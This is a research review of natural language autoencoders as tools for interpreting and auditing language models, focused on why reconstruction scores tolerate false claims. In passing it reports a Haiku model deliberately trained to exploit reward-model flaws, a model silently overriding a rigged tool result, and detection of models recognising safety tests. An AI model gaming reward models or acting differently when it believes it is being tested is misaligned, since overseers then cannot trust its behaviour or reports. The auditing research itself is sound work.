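An explanation can contain claims about the text the target was reading and about what the target is doing with it. Anyone with the text can check the first kind. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, pick out the checkable claims and judge them. The judge was generally reliable but sometimes put claims in the wrong category. The rates below are for this NLA, which had an FVE of 0.61, and come from *How robust are natural language autoencoders*.

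| Kind of claim | Example | Share supported |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text is about historical records of the Joseon dynasty | 64% |
| Named entity | The text mentions a Korean figure named Jungjong | 28% |
| Specific detail | The text contains a particular quotation | 24% |

Most of the false claims were related to the text. For example, one explanation of a passage about Korean historical records had the right country and subject but the wrong source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that does not appear in the passage.

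With more training, the FVE rose but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. In the smaller NLA that *How robust are natural language autoencoders* trained in the standard way, the share of true claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. The round-trip score can therefore improve a great deal without the descriptions becoming more truthful.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tried using the reconstructor to check individual claims. In theory, a claim that does not reflect the activation should contribute little to rebuilding it. They deleted claims from explanations one at a time and measured how much the reconstruction error grew. On average, deleting a true claim increased the error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text increased it more than deleting an unrelated false claim.

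Both trends were noisy within single texts, and the paper calls the reconstructor "only a weak per-claim verifier". One likely reason is that claims overlap. If an explanation mentions both Korean historical records and a king named Jungjong, deleting the first may barely affect the reconstruction because the name still points to Korean history. The true claim then looks useless, while the name seems to help even if the text never mentions the king. In a test in *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, named entities accounted for most of the reconstruction although 90% of the specifics were false.

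Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that claims the verbalizer repeated were more likely to be true. They had it explain the activations at the last ten tokens of each text, then counted how many of the earlier explanations contained each claim from the final one. Each explanation comes from a different activation, so there is no particular reason for a detail invented in one to appear in the next. But the same verbalizer writes all ten, so its habitual mistakes will recur too. Themes may also account for part of the result, since they are more often right than details and probably recur more often.

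The paper also compares explanations with the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in the same activation. They agreed strongly, but the features tend to be broad concepts, so they can support a mention of "Korean history" more easily than one of "Jungjong". Paraphrasing an explanation or translating it into French lowered the FVE only slightly, which suggests that the reconstructor relied mostly on the words' ordinary meaning.

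In five further tests, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues knew what information to expect in the activation and checked whether the explanation contained it. Results improved with training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only a little, as when the Opus 4.6 NLA went from 83% to 86% on a classification test. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so they are useful for comparing NLAs but do not show that an NLA finds anything a reader of the text would miss.

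None of this directly measures whether claims about what the target is doing are accurate. If an explanation includes the claim that the model suspects a trick, the text is not enough to determine whether the claim is true, and the 64% for themes may not apply to such claims.

### Changing a rhyme

One way to test a claim about a model's internal activity is to change the claim and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a rhyming couplet. The first line, about someone who sees a carrot, ends with "grab it", and Opus 4.6 completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

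Lindsey and colleagues had already found that an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, represents possible rhymes such as "rabbit" before it begins the second line. The explanation of Opus 4.6's activation at the line break also mentioned a rabbit several times, but it included invented details, such as the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which is not in the prompt.

The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" throughout the explanation. The reconstructor built one activation from the original explanation and another from the edited one. The difference between them, Δ, is the direction in which the edit moves the activation. The researchers added it to the target's real activation h at the line break, with α setting the strength:

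h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

At an α of 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation. At that strength and above, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit". Its most common endings were "mouse" and "house", in roughly equal numbers, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

The steering succeeded only about half the time. Some completions were muddled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the one built from the edited explanation had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Haiku 3.5, at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning. The plan in Opus 4.6 may therefore matter most at a different layer or be spread over several tokens, or the reconstruction may be too rough.

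The success of the steering is evidence for the claims about the rhyme but not for the rest of the explanation. The white jacket is in both versions of the explanation, so subtracting one activation from the other should largely cancel its effect on the reconstruction. It also removes much of the reconstructor's error, which is why steering can work when replacement fails.

Steering with a vector built from the word "mouse" might also just make the model more likely to write "mouse", whether or not it had planned a rhyme. A second experiment avoids this problem by using an edit that doesn't mention any particular answer. Opus 4.6 had to give a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steered in the resulting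 direction at a single token of the instructions. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector. However, small changes to the prompt alter the model's choice between odd and even, and the experiment did not seem to work through Anthropic's public interface.

### How auditors use the explanations

Auditors at Anthropic use NLAs mainly to find things worth investigating. They read the explanations for themes, give more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, and look for independent evidence before they trust a finding. For example, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the explanations mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and even before the user mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the Russian reply. The researchers suspected faulty training data, and later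 found training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not.

In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on its own answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributed to an output. The graphs showed that the model drew on both numbers but more strongly on its own. The explanations also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive.

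It is harder to tell whether a model believes it is in a safety test when it doesn't say so. There is no record of that belief, so the researchers varied conditions that should affect it and checked whether the explanations changed in the expected direction. For each conversation, they took explanations at 50 random tokens in the model's responses and flagged the conversation if any explanation referred to an evaluation.

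Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports flags on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, on 16% of tests for destructive actions while coding, and on under 1% of real conversations on claude.ai. Pushing the model's internal state towards a representation of being tested raised the rate, and pushing it away lowered the rate. When Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though several of the differences were within the noise.

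The rates mean little on their own because they depend on the decision to look at 50 tokens. If one explanation in a thousand mentioned an evaluation by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the method would wrongly flag about 5% of conversations. It can also miss cases. In a test that gives the model an opportunity for blackmail, the model wrote openly about being tested more often than the explanations revealed it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the rates only to compare evaluations or conditions.

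They also tested whether NLAs help with a complete audit. Anthropic researchers had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score responses during training. For instance, it put chocolate in recipes because invented documents in its training data described this as something reward models prefer. An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover the motive behind such habits without access to the training data. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA. Without one, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even when it had other interpretability tools. The NLA had not been trained on the invented documents either, although it started as a copy of the model that had.

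The NLA helped the agent connect the odd habits it found to a common cause, but did not significantly increase the number it found. The results also depended on the layer. NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned particular biases, such as the one for chocolate, but not reward models.

Auditors have continued to use the method on newer models. Bazzani and Mossing describe a case from the training of Claude Opus 4.8 in which the explanations referred to a grader that appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. An NLA writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it explains, so it is impractical for auditors to explain every token in a conversation longer than about ten thousand tokens.

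Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether an NLA can reveal information that the target uses but cannot readily report. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess the age of a blogger, the period of an old book or the native language of a student writing in English. It guessed better from NLA explanations than from the documents with almost every wording of the question. This advantage may not extend to stronger models, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the documents alone.

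All of Bazzani and Mossing's measures of the NLAs improved during the first 100 of 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the explanations became worse at dating books and at naming a plausible method behind the target's answers to maths problems. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details that help reconstruction may have displaced details that help an auditor. An auditor who compares two versions of an NLA by FVE alone could therefore choose the less useful one.

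## Why can a description pass when single claims in it are false?

When Anthropic announced NLAs, it wrote: "We consider an explanation to be good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction." This standard tests whether the explanation contains enough to rebuild the activation, not whether each claim in it is supported. If two explanations differ in one claim but lead to the same vector, they get the same score, so training does not favour the true one.

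A false claim can raise the score. If a text is about Korean history, naming the wrong king may help the reconstructor more than naming no king. The right name might help more, but it can't influence training unless the verbalizer writes it. Even then, training compares whole explanations, which usually differ in many ways besides the name.

### Identifying a state and explaining it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) distinguish between identifying an internal state and explaining it. A description identifies a state if it gives enough detail to pick it out from other states, and explains the state if it gives the state's role in producing the model's output. Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction rewards only identification.

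In their example, an explanation says that the state fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the vector from the list of words alone. If so, the score stays the same when the second claim is deleted or replaced with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class. In practice, the extra words will probably shift the vector a little. But the score then depends on where they shift it, so a false claim can score as well as a true one if it shifts the vector to the same region.

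Šekrst and Geld contrast this with an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, who asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If Texas had played no part in the answer, the swap should not have had this effect. Reconstruction provides no similar prediction of what should happen if a claim is false. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first phrase shows how the model got from Dallas to Austin. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that the example is idealized, because the real activation holds much more than Texas and the two phrases would not rebuild it equally well.

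Their distinction also weakens some of the evidence for NLAs. When researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in an explanation and steered the model to match, the model gave odd numbers more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words identified a state that affects the choice. But that state could be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, and all three would respond to the steering the same way. Explanations also mentioned evaluations less often or equally often when prompts looked more realistic. A belief about being tested would produce this pattern, but so would a state that only registers artificial prompts or benchmark formatting.

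The paper's argument is philosophical and does not establish how often reconstruction misses a false claim in practice. Experiments have so far measured this only for claims about the text, which Šekrst and Geld count as identifying. These should be the easier case, because the reconstructor can use them and anyone can check them against the text.

### Changing one claim at a time

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) audited the public NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on ordinary web text. A language model picked out the most noticeable specific claims in each explanation. Another model then changed one claim to a false alternative and left the rest alone. The reconstructor rebuilt the activation from both versions, and Dingeto compared the scores.

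The score is based on the cosine between the rebuilt vector ĥ and the real activation h, which is 1 when they point the same way:

r = (cos(ĥ, h) − c₀) / (1 − c₀)

Here c₀ is the average cosine between reconstructions and activations from other texts. A score of 0 therefore means the reconstruction is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Dingeto calls a claim *grounded* if changing it lowers r by more than a chosen threshold.

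The unchanged explanations scored 0.84, but the reconstruction depended on very few of the 1,517 claims.

| Fall in score required | Claims that met it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0.02 | 4.2% | 3.2–5.2% |
| More than 0.05 | 2.1% | 1.5–2.9% |
| More than 0.10 | 1.6% | 1.0–2.2% |

A true claim can be ungrounded if other words in the explanation carry the same information, so these figures do not mean that 98% of the claims were false. Dingeto's other tests suggest that this overlap is large. Paraphrasing an explanation lowered its score only from 0.84 to 0.75, but masking all its content words lowered it to 0.04. The reconstructor depends on those words, even though it hardly ever depends on a single claim. Dingeto concludes that the score reflects the gist of the text.

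The share of grounded claims is also a lower bound, because the test is not very sensitive. In a control with a topic known to be in the activation, reconstruction recovered the topic only 28% of the time. If the audit missed grounded claims at the same rate, the real share would be about 7.5% instead of 2.1%. This is only a rough estimate because the control used a different procedure, but even at 7.5%, most specific claims would be ungrounded.

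Careless editing can produce the opposite error. One editing model that Dingeto tried made valid changes only 68.4% of the time. Most of its invalid edits also rewrote nearby text, which made the share of grounded claims look about seven times as large. The editor used for the final results made valid changes 99.3% of the time.

### Choosing between a description and its rival

A very small drop in the score could still be useful if the true version reliably scored higher. In the October 2026 draft *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Kevin Denamganaï tested this by recording which description scored higher, however narrow the margin. He also used a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, probably the same one, and took activations from near the end of 40 real chatbot conversations.

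For each activation, Denamganaï compared the NLA's explanation with up to eight competing descriptions. The reconstructor built a vector from each, and the description whose vector was closer to the real activation won. Some competitors were explanations of other conversations. Others were *rivals*, fluent copies of the original explanation with one or a few claims made false. In one rival, the only change was from "trademark" to "copyright", which made one claim false and left eight others unchanged.

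| Competing description | Comparisons won by the original |
|---|---|
| Explanation of another conversation | 100% (320 of 320) |
| Rival with one false claim | 60.2% |
| Copy with one word swapped mechanically | 48.0–50.9% |

The explanations identified their activations almost perfectly but beat the rivals only 60.2% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. That figure comes from only 35 conversations, and its 95% interval, 47.1% to 72.8%, includes 50%. Rivals intended to have two or four false claims gave similar results. These rivals still differed from the original by only one or two words, so this is not strong evidence that extra errors make no difference.

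The reconstructor also matched descriptions to the right activation about as well when they contained a false claim. Choosing among 40 activations, it succeeded 95.0% of the time with the originals and 94.9% with the rivals. Unfamiliar wording is unlikely to explain the rivals' success, since a typical paraphrase by an outside model produced a change of only 2.1% of the distance to another conversation's explanation.

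The test's main weakness is that it assumes the original explanation is true. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues had a judge model check explanations from the released Qwen NLA against other texts. It rated 92.6% of the explanations' claims as unsupported or contradicted. If many of the original claims in Denamganaï's test were also false, some comparisons were between two false claims, and even a perfect judge of truth would have no reason to prefer either. Denamganaï acknowledges that both versions can be false and that his assumption avoids this problem without solving it. The 60.2% may therefore understate how well the reconstructor separates true claims from false ones.

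The sample also shrank because Denamganaï kept only the 48% of one-claim rivals in which a judge model confirmed a change of meaning. Many of the others had only swapped in a near-synonym, such as "advantages" for "benefits".

### A small step at right angles

Angles between vectors help explain why a false claim adds so little reconstruction error. In Denamganaï's experiments, the vector rebuilt from an original explanation was typically 22 degrees away from the real activation. Changing one token moved the rebuilt vector by 1.6 degrees in a direction nearly perpendicular to the existing error, so its distance from the real activation barely changed.

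A step at right angles hardly changes the distance to the target. Someone standing 22 metres east of a tree who walks 1.6 metres north ends up √(22² + 1.6²) = 22.06 metres from it. The formula for angles between vectors is slightly different but gives almost the same result:

cos(new error) = cos 22° × cos 1.6° = 0.92718 × 0.99961 = 0.92682

The error rises by about 0.06 degrees, to 22.055 degrees. A step of the same size directly away from the real activation would have raised it by 1.6 degrees, nearly 30 times as much.

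The measured averages agree with this calculation. Rivals with one false claim increased the error by 0.06 degrees and single mechanical word swaps by 0.05 degrees, while substituting another conversation's explanation increased it by 23.86 degrees. Light paraphrases, which were meant to keep every claim, increased it by 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much as the rivals with one false claim.

Some steps must have leaned towards the real activation, because the original description won only about 60% of the comparisons. If every step had been exactly at right angles, the increase would still have been small, but the original would have won every time by a tiny margin. By the same geometry, a lean of just over 2 degrees is enough for the edited description to score higher. The winner therefore depends on small differences in direction, which are only weakly connected with truth. In this 3,584-dimensional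 space, two unrelated directions are almost always close to a right angle, so a change that had nothing to do with the error would produce a similar angle.

Denamganaï suggests that a description with a false claim can pass because the reconstructor maps text to vectors smoothly. Two descriptions that differ in one word are nearly the same string, so a smooth reconstructor produces nearly the same vector from both. He offers formal versions of this idea as conjectures, without proof.

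### True claims that earn no reward

A better reconstructor would reduce the 22-degree error, but even a perfect one would leave some claims untested. Lek and colleagues show this with a short calculation. Let H be an activation and u the reconstructor's guess, both scaled to length 1. The squared distance between them is then 2 − 2H·u. Several activations may fit the same explanation, so let μ be their average. The expected loss is:

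average of ‖H − u‖² = 2 − 2μ·u

The best guess points in the same direction as μ, which makes μ·u equal to the length of μ, written ‖μ‖. No reconstructor can do better than:

minimum loss = 2 − 2‖μ‖

The minimum depends only on the average of the activations that fit the explanation. So an explanation can rule out many activations without changing the minimum, as long as the average stays the same.

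Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The first two rows of the table are Lek and colleagues' example, and the others follow from the same formula.

| Explanation | Directions that fit | ‖μ‖ | Minimum loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Right, left, up, down | 0 | 2 |
| "Horizontal" | Right, left | 0 | 2 |
| "Right or up" | Right, up | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| "Right" | Right | 1 | 0 |

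"Horizontal" and "right or up" each rule out half the possibilities, but only "right or up" reduces the loss, to 0.59. With "horizontal", right and left cancel out, so the average is still zero and the loss is still 2. The reward therefore depends on how the remaining possibilities are arranged as well as how many there are.

The same cancellation can keep a false claim from being detected. If the activation points right or left and the verbalizer writes "vertical", the reconstructor may guess up. That guess is at right angles to both right and left, so the loss is 2, the same as the average loss for the true word "horizontal".

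Real activations that fit an explanation will rarely cancel exactly, and Lek and colleagues did not measure how often they come close. The calculation proves that reconstruction can ignore a true and useful distinction, but not that this causes most false claims in practice. The calculation is also why they propose Flow-NLA, a version of the method with a different reward.

### Do false claims increase with training?

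If reconstruction does not reliably penalize false claims, training on it is unlikely to remove them. Lek and colleagues tested this by retraining NLAs with Anthropic's method for three open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B). A judge model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, split each explanation into claims and compared them with the source text. Their *assertion risk* is the share of claims that the source text contradicts or does not support. The judge also counted writing defects, such as unclear wording, contradictions and needless repetition, without seeing the source.

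One source text reads "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell". The explanation correctly includes the theme of a person's real name, but it gives three different false names in turn: Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. Two of the surnames end like "Grizzell", which may have helped the reconstructor.

Lek and colleagues combined assertion risk, R, and writing defects per explanation, D, into one index, measured relative to the start of reinforcement learning:

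I(t) = ½ [R(t)/R(0) + D(t)/D(0)]

The index rose with FVE in all three models (correlations of 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus). These correlations are weaker evidence about false claims than they look, because any two quantities that rise steadily during training will correlate, whether or not one causes the other.

Writing defects also account for most of the rise in the index. Late in training, assertion risk was at most 11 points above its starting level, an increase of about a sixth. Writing defects had nearly doubled or more than doubled, rising by 0.71 to 1.00 per explanation to about 1.4 to 1.6.

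This makes the result easier to reconcile with that of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat while writing quality declined. Both studies found worse writing, and they disagree only on whether false claims became somewhat more common. Neither found that false claims became less common, as one would expect if reconstruction reliably penalized them.

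Several differences could explain the disagreement. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied three Claude models, starting with summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. Lek and colleagues studied much smaller open models, starting with summaries by Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so their NLAs may have learned different patterns before reinforcement learning. The judges and texts also differed. Measures of false claims depend on how the judge treats details that the text neither confirms nor contradicts, and Lek and colleagues count these as faults. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* also reported a falling share of true claims in a small NLA, so model size may matter, but no study has varied size alone.

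Explanations can be useful even when most of their claims are unsupported. In the next table, the judge saw only an explanation. It had to either identify properties of the source text, such as topic or tense, or choose the text's real continuation from ten candidates.

| NLA | Properties identified | Continuation chosen correctly | Assertion risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, released | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
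| Gemma-3-12B, released | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B, released | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, released | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, retrained | 79.7% | 97.6% | 83.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B, retrained | 84.2% | 96.2% | 77.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, retrained | 77.5% | 96.0% | 81.3% |

The released Qwen NLA has the highest assertion risk, but the judge still chose the right continuation 98% of the time using its descriptions. Choosing among ten continuations mostly requires telling them apart, and a rough idea of the topic and style is often enough for that. The figures come from a single judge model, and Lek and colleagues caution that differences in how they ran the models limit what can be attributed to the training objective.

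### The case for reconstruction

One defence of the check is that some details are not in the activation. Dingeto trained linear probes to read the activations directly. After correcting for chance, the probes recovered specific facts about 6% of the time and the gist about 18% of the time from a single position in the text. If the activation holds no record of a king's name, changing the name in the explanation should not affect a good reconstruction, and the lack of effect correctly indicates that the activation doesn't support the claim. But a reader who sees only the explanation, with the name still in it, and its overall score of 0.84 can't tell that the name is unsupported.

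The missing details may also appear at other layers. Dingeto took 316 false claims whose correct value was a single token and checked whether that token was among the 50 most likely outputs at different layers. It was 0.6% of the time at the layer the NLA reads and 10.1% of the time near the end of the model. Reading a later layer might recover some details, but most would still be missing.

The explanations do convey some details. Lek and colleagues paired similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and asked the judge a question with a different answer for each. At the start of reinforcement learning, the probability the judge gave to the right answer was typically about two to three times as high after reading the matching explanation as after reading the other text's explanation. Within a few hundred updates, it was about three to eleven times as high.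 Most of this gap arose because the other text's explanation misled the judge, and the rest because the matching explanation helped. Explanations that contained only the topic would not have produced this gap.

A second defence is that the reconstructor weakly favours true claims. In Denamganaï's test, the original description beat one-claim rivals 60.2% of the time, but mechanical word swaps only about half the time. He had expected fluent false claims to be harder to reject than clumsy substitutions. Within the same conversations, the difference in the one-claim test was 14.5 points (p = 0.048), so it could still be due to chance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a similar tendency when they deleted claims one at a time.

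Šekrst and Geld interpret the deletion result differently. Deleting a false claim related to the text did more harm than deleting an unrelated one, which suggests that the reconstructor responds to closeness in meaning. True claims would then do best because they are usually closest to the text, and the preference for them would be real but hold only on average. A false claim very close to the truth, such as "copyright" for "trademark", is the hardest to detect and the most likely to mislead a reader.

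The last defence is that people can rely on themes and ignore details, as Anthropic's auditors do. Themes are right more often than details, although about a third of them were still unsupported. Šekrst and Geld object that this approach works best where people need it least. Researchers can confirm a theme about ordinary behaviour by steering the model or inspecting its training data, but they may have no independent test for a hidden goal in a deployed model.

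### Does the same argument apply to captions?

Captions show a similar gap between identifying a source and describing it truthfully. CAMScore almost always matched human judgments when one of two captions belonged to a different photograph, but Fathi and colleagues' diffusion classifier did little better than guessing when a caption was wrong about one of the smaller objects. This pattern resembles Denamganaï's, though the size of the gap is not meaningful because the two results come from different systems and tests.

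The right-angle calculation applies exactly to a comparator that measures differences pixel by pixel. A picture is then a list of numbers, some of which change if the sofa is the wrong colour and others if a ball is invented. If the two areas don't overlap, the two changes are at right angles, so an error of 22 units from the sofa and one of 1.6 units from the ball combine to give a total error of 22.06 units. The ball contributes only 0.5% of the total squared error.

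Lek and colleagues' calculation applies here with a slight change, because an image generator draws one possibility instead of an average. Given only the word "horizontal", a generator that chooses at random would draw right half the time and left half the time. If the source points right, the squared distance is 0 for a picture that points right and 4 for one that points left, so the average is again 2. Keeping the best match from several pictures would reveal the value of the word, but averaging their scores would not.

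Image checks have an advantage because a picture has separate regions. ESREAL can look for the ball in both pictures and ignore the sofa. An activation has no known region for the word "trademark", so the comparator has to use the whole vector.

The defence based on missing details is also weaker for captions. An activation may hold no record of a name in the text, but a clear photograph shows whether a ball is on the sofa. If a false claim about the ball passes, the generator or the comparator has failed. The defence applies fully only to claims that no photograph could settle, such as the dog's name or why it is waiting. A claim about why the dog is waiting is also the closest caption equivalent to Šekrst and Geld's example about softening bad news.

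## What happens when the describer and the generator share expectations?

Brislin worried about two translators who share a rule for swapping words, such as "friend" for "amigo". A describer and a generator can share broader expectations about which things usually go together. If a captioner falsely mentions a refrigerator because kitchens usually have one, the generator may draw one for the same reason, even if the caption doesn't mention it. The false claim then makes little difference to the picture.

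### A refrigerator and an umbrella

Suppose a photograph shows a kitchen without a refrigerator. One caption falsely adds a refrigerator, and another falsely adds a red umbrella. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| False claim | Chance of drawing the object with the claim | Chance without the claim | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerator | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.2 | 0.15 |
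| Red umbrella | 0.90 | 0.02 | 45 | 0.88 |

The ratio measures how strongly an object's presence in the new picture suggests that the caption mentions it. If someone starts with a 50% probability that the caption mentions a refrigerator, seeing one in the new picture should raise that probability only to 54%. Seeing the umbrella should raise the probability that the caption mentions it from 50% to 98%.

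The difference determines the effect on the score. If an extra object lowers a picture's score by 0.10, falsely claiming a refrigerator lowers the average score by 0.015, and falsely claiming an umbrella lowers it by 0.088. The refrigerator claim has less effect because the generator also draws a refrigerator from the true caption four times out of five, and that picture loses points too. If the check draws one picture with the claim and one without it, the two will match on whether a refrigerator appears 77% of the time, but on whether an umbrella appears only 12% of the time.

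Shared expectations affect some versions of the check less. ESREAL checks only objects that the caption mentions, so it would usually penalize the false refrigerator and ignore one that the generator added by default. In that case, the result depends almost entirely on the detector. Likelihood scoring also helps because it uses the probability that the generator leaves out the refrigerator, which is absent from the photograph. That probability is 0.20 with the true caption and 0.05 with the false one, which favours the true caption by four to one. For the umbrella, the odds are about ten to one.

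These figures depend only on the generator, whose defaults weaken the check for typical objects no matter which model wrote the caption. The describer's expectations determine how many of its false claims are about typical objects. If one false claim in ten resembles the refrigerator and the rest resemble the umbrella, the average difference is 0.81. If nine in ten resemble the refrigerator, the average falls to 0.22.

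### Are captioners' false claims typical ones?

In the example from Rohrbach and colleagues, the invented fork beside the broccoli is what one would expect next to a plate of food. POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about objects in photographs, tests whether such errors are common. Half of its questions are about objects that are present, and the rest are about absent objects selected in one of three ways: at random, from the objects most common in the whole collection, or from those that most often appear alongside the objects in the photograph.

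Gao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *AIGCs Confuse AI Too*, ran POPE on five vision-language models. The table shows how often each model wrongly answered "yes" about an absent object, calculated from its accuracy and its overall share of "yes" answers.

| Model | Random object | Common object | Object that usually goes with the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 39% | 52% | 52% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 77% | 90% | 91% |
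| LLaVA | 74% | 88% | 93% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 11% | 18% | 31% |
| Qwen-VL | 2% | 5% | 10% |

All five models made more mistakes about objects that fit the scene than about random ones. The effect was proportionally largest in the two most accurate models: LLaVA-1.5 made nearly three times as many errors, and Qwen-VL almost five times as many. MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl made about as many mistakes about objects that are common everywhere as about those that fit the scene. These models date from 2023 and were answering questions, so their error rates don't apply to today's captions, but the direction of the effect is consistent across them.

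Yu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?*, used GPT-4o to mark the words that conflicted with the image in 1,000 image-caption pairs. A vision-language model then estimated the probability of each word twice, once with the image and once from the preceding words alone. The false words tended to be easier to predict from the text alone, as they would be if the captioner had relied on common word patterns rather than the image. However, the overlap with the true words was large, and the paper is an unfinished draft with some figures still blank.

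Captioners also make errors that don't fit the scene. LLaVA claimed that an elderly man in a suit on a porch was holding a tennis racket, which few people would expect, and a round trip caught the claim. None of these studies measured what share of false claims in captions are typical of the scene. But a test that uses artificial errors can easily overstate how well the check works, because those errors may be unusually out of place, as when GPT-4 adds a sports car to a caption about horses on a beach.

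### Hidden omissions and shared blind spots

Now suppose the kitchen does have a refrigerator and the caption leaves it out. The generator still draws one 80% of the time, so the new picture usually matches the photograph and the omission barely lowers the score. Leaving out the umbrella would lower it a lot. Training a captioner on this score would therefore do little to discourage it from omitting whatever the generator supplies by default.

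In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) ran single round trips on photographs of people. LLaVA-NeXT described each person's activity or emotion in at most 50 to 60 words, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large drew a new picture from the description. Most descriptions used neutral words such as "person", and few mentioned age or ethnicity, so the generator had to fill these in. The people in the new pictures tended to be younger than those in the photographs, and in the experiments on emotions they were also more often women.

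The same omission can be harder to detect for some photographs than for others. If a caption calls a smiling young woman "a happy person", the generator may well draw a young woman, and nothing seems to be missing. The new picture is more likely to reveal the omission if the same caption describes a smiling old man. Captions of typical subjects can therefore score as more complete than captions of unusual ones, even if all of them leave out the same facts.

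Generating more pictures does not remove a generator's default imagery. *ACVA-Bench* (2026), a test of how image models depict abstract ideas, includes three pictures that GPT-Image-2 generated for "marriage" and three for "freedom". Wedding rings and hearts recur in the first set, and open arms or released birds in the second. If a caption of a wedding photograph falsely mentioned rings, all the pictures generated from it might contain rings even if that claim were removed. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) shows a more extreme case in Midjourney, another image generator, which returned nearly the same picture, a woman with a bird in place of a hat, for quite different prompts that it could not interpret.

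The comparator could still detect that the photograph has no refrigerator, unless it has the same expectation. Suppose a vision-language model lists the objects in the photograph and the generated image, and wrongly lists a refrigerator in the photograph. The lists then agree, and the false claim passes. LLaVA-1.5 made this kind of mistake for about 31% of absent objects that fit the scene. The risk is probably higher for a false claim already in a caption, because whatever misled the describer about that photograph may also mislead a similar comparator. If the same model is used as both describer and comparator, it may repeat the mistake almost every time.

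Comparators may also interpret generated pictures less accurately than photographs. Gao and colleagues made synthetic versions of the POPE images and kept only those that closely matched the originals. On the questions with randomly chosen absent objects, LLaVA-1.5 missed 9% of the objects that were present in the photographs and 20% of those that should have been present in the synthetic versions. Some of those objects may have been absent from the synthetic images despite the filtering. If they were present, a comparator like LLaVA-1.5 could also miss an invented object that the generator drew. Errors in judging generated faces could similarly account for some of the shift that Dogan and colleagues measured, because they used LLaVA-NeXT to judge the age and gender of the people in the pictures as well as to write the descriptions.

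### Where shared expectations come from

Captioners and image generators learn from images and text collected from the web, where some things appear together far more often than others. People also photograph and describe selectively, so the patterns in the data differ from those in the world. Models from two companies can therefore end up with similar expectations even if they were trained on separate collections.

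Models can also share components. LLaVA uses an image encoder from CLIP, several versions of Stable Diffusion use CLIP's text encoder, and ESREAL uses CLIP to compare regions of the pictures. If CLIP represents two scenes almost identically, the captioner, the generator and the comparator may all have trouble distinguishing them. A shared text encoder may explain why Stable Diffusion 2 and OpenCLIP made the same mistake about fruit colours in the tests by Fathi and colleagues, though the tests did not isolate the encoder's effect.

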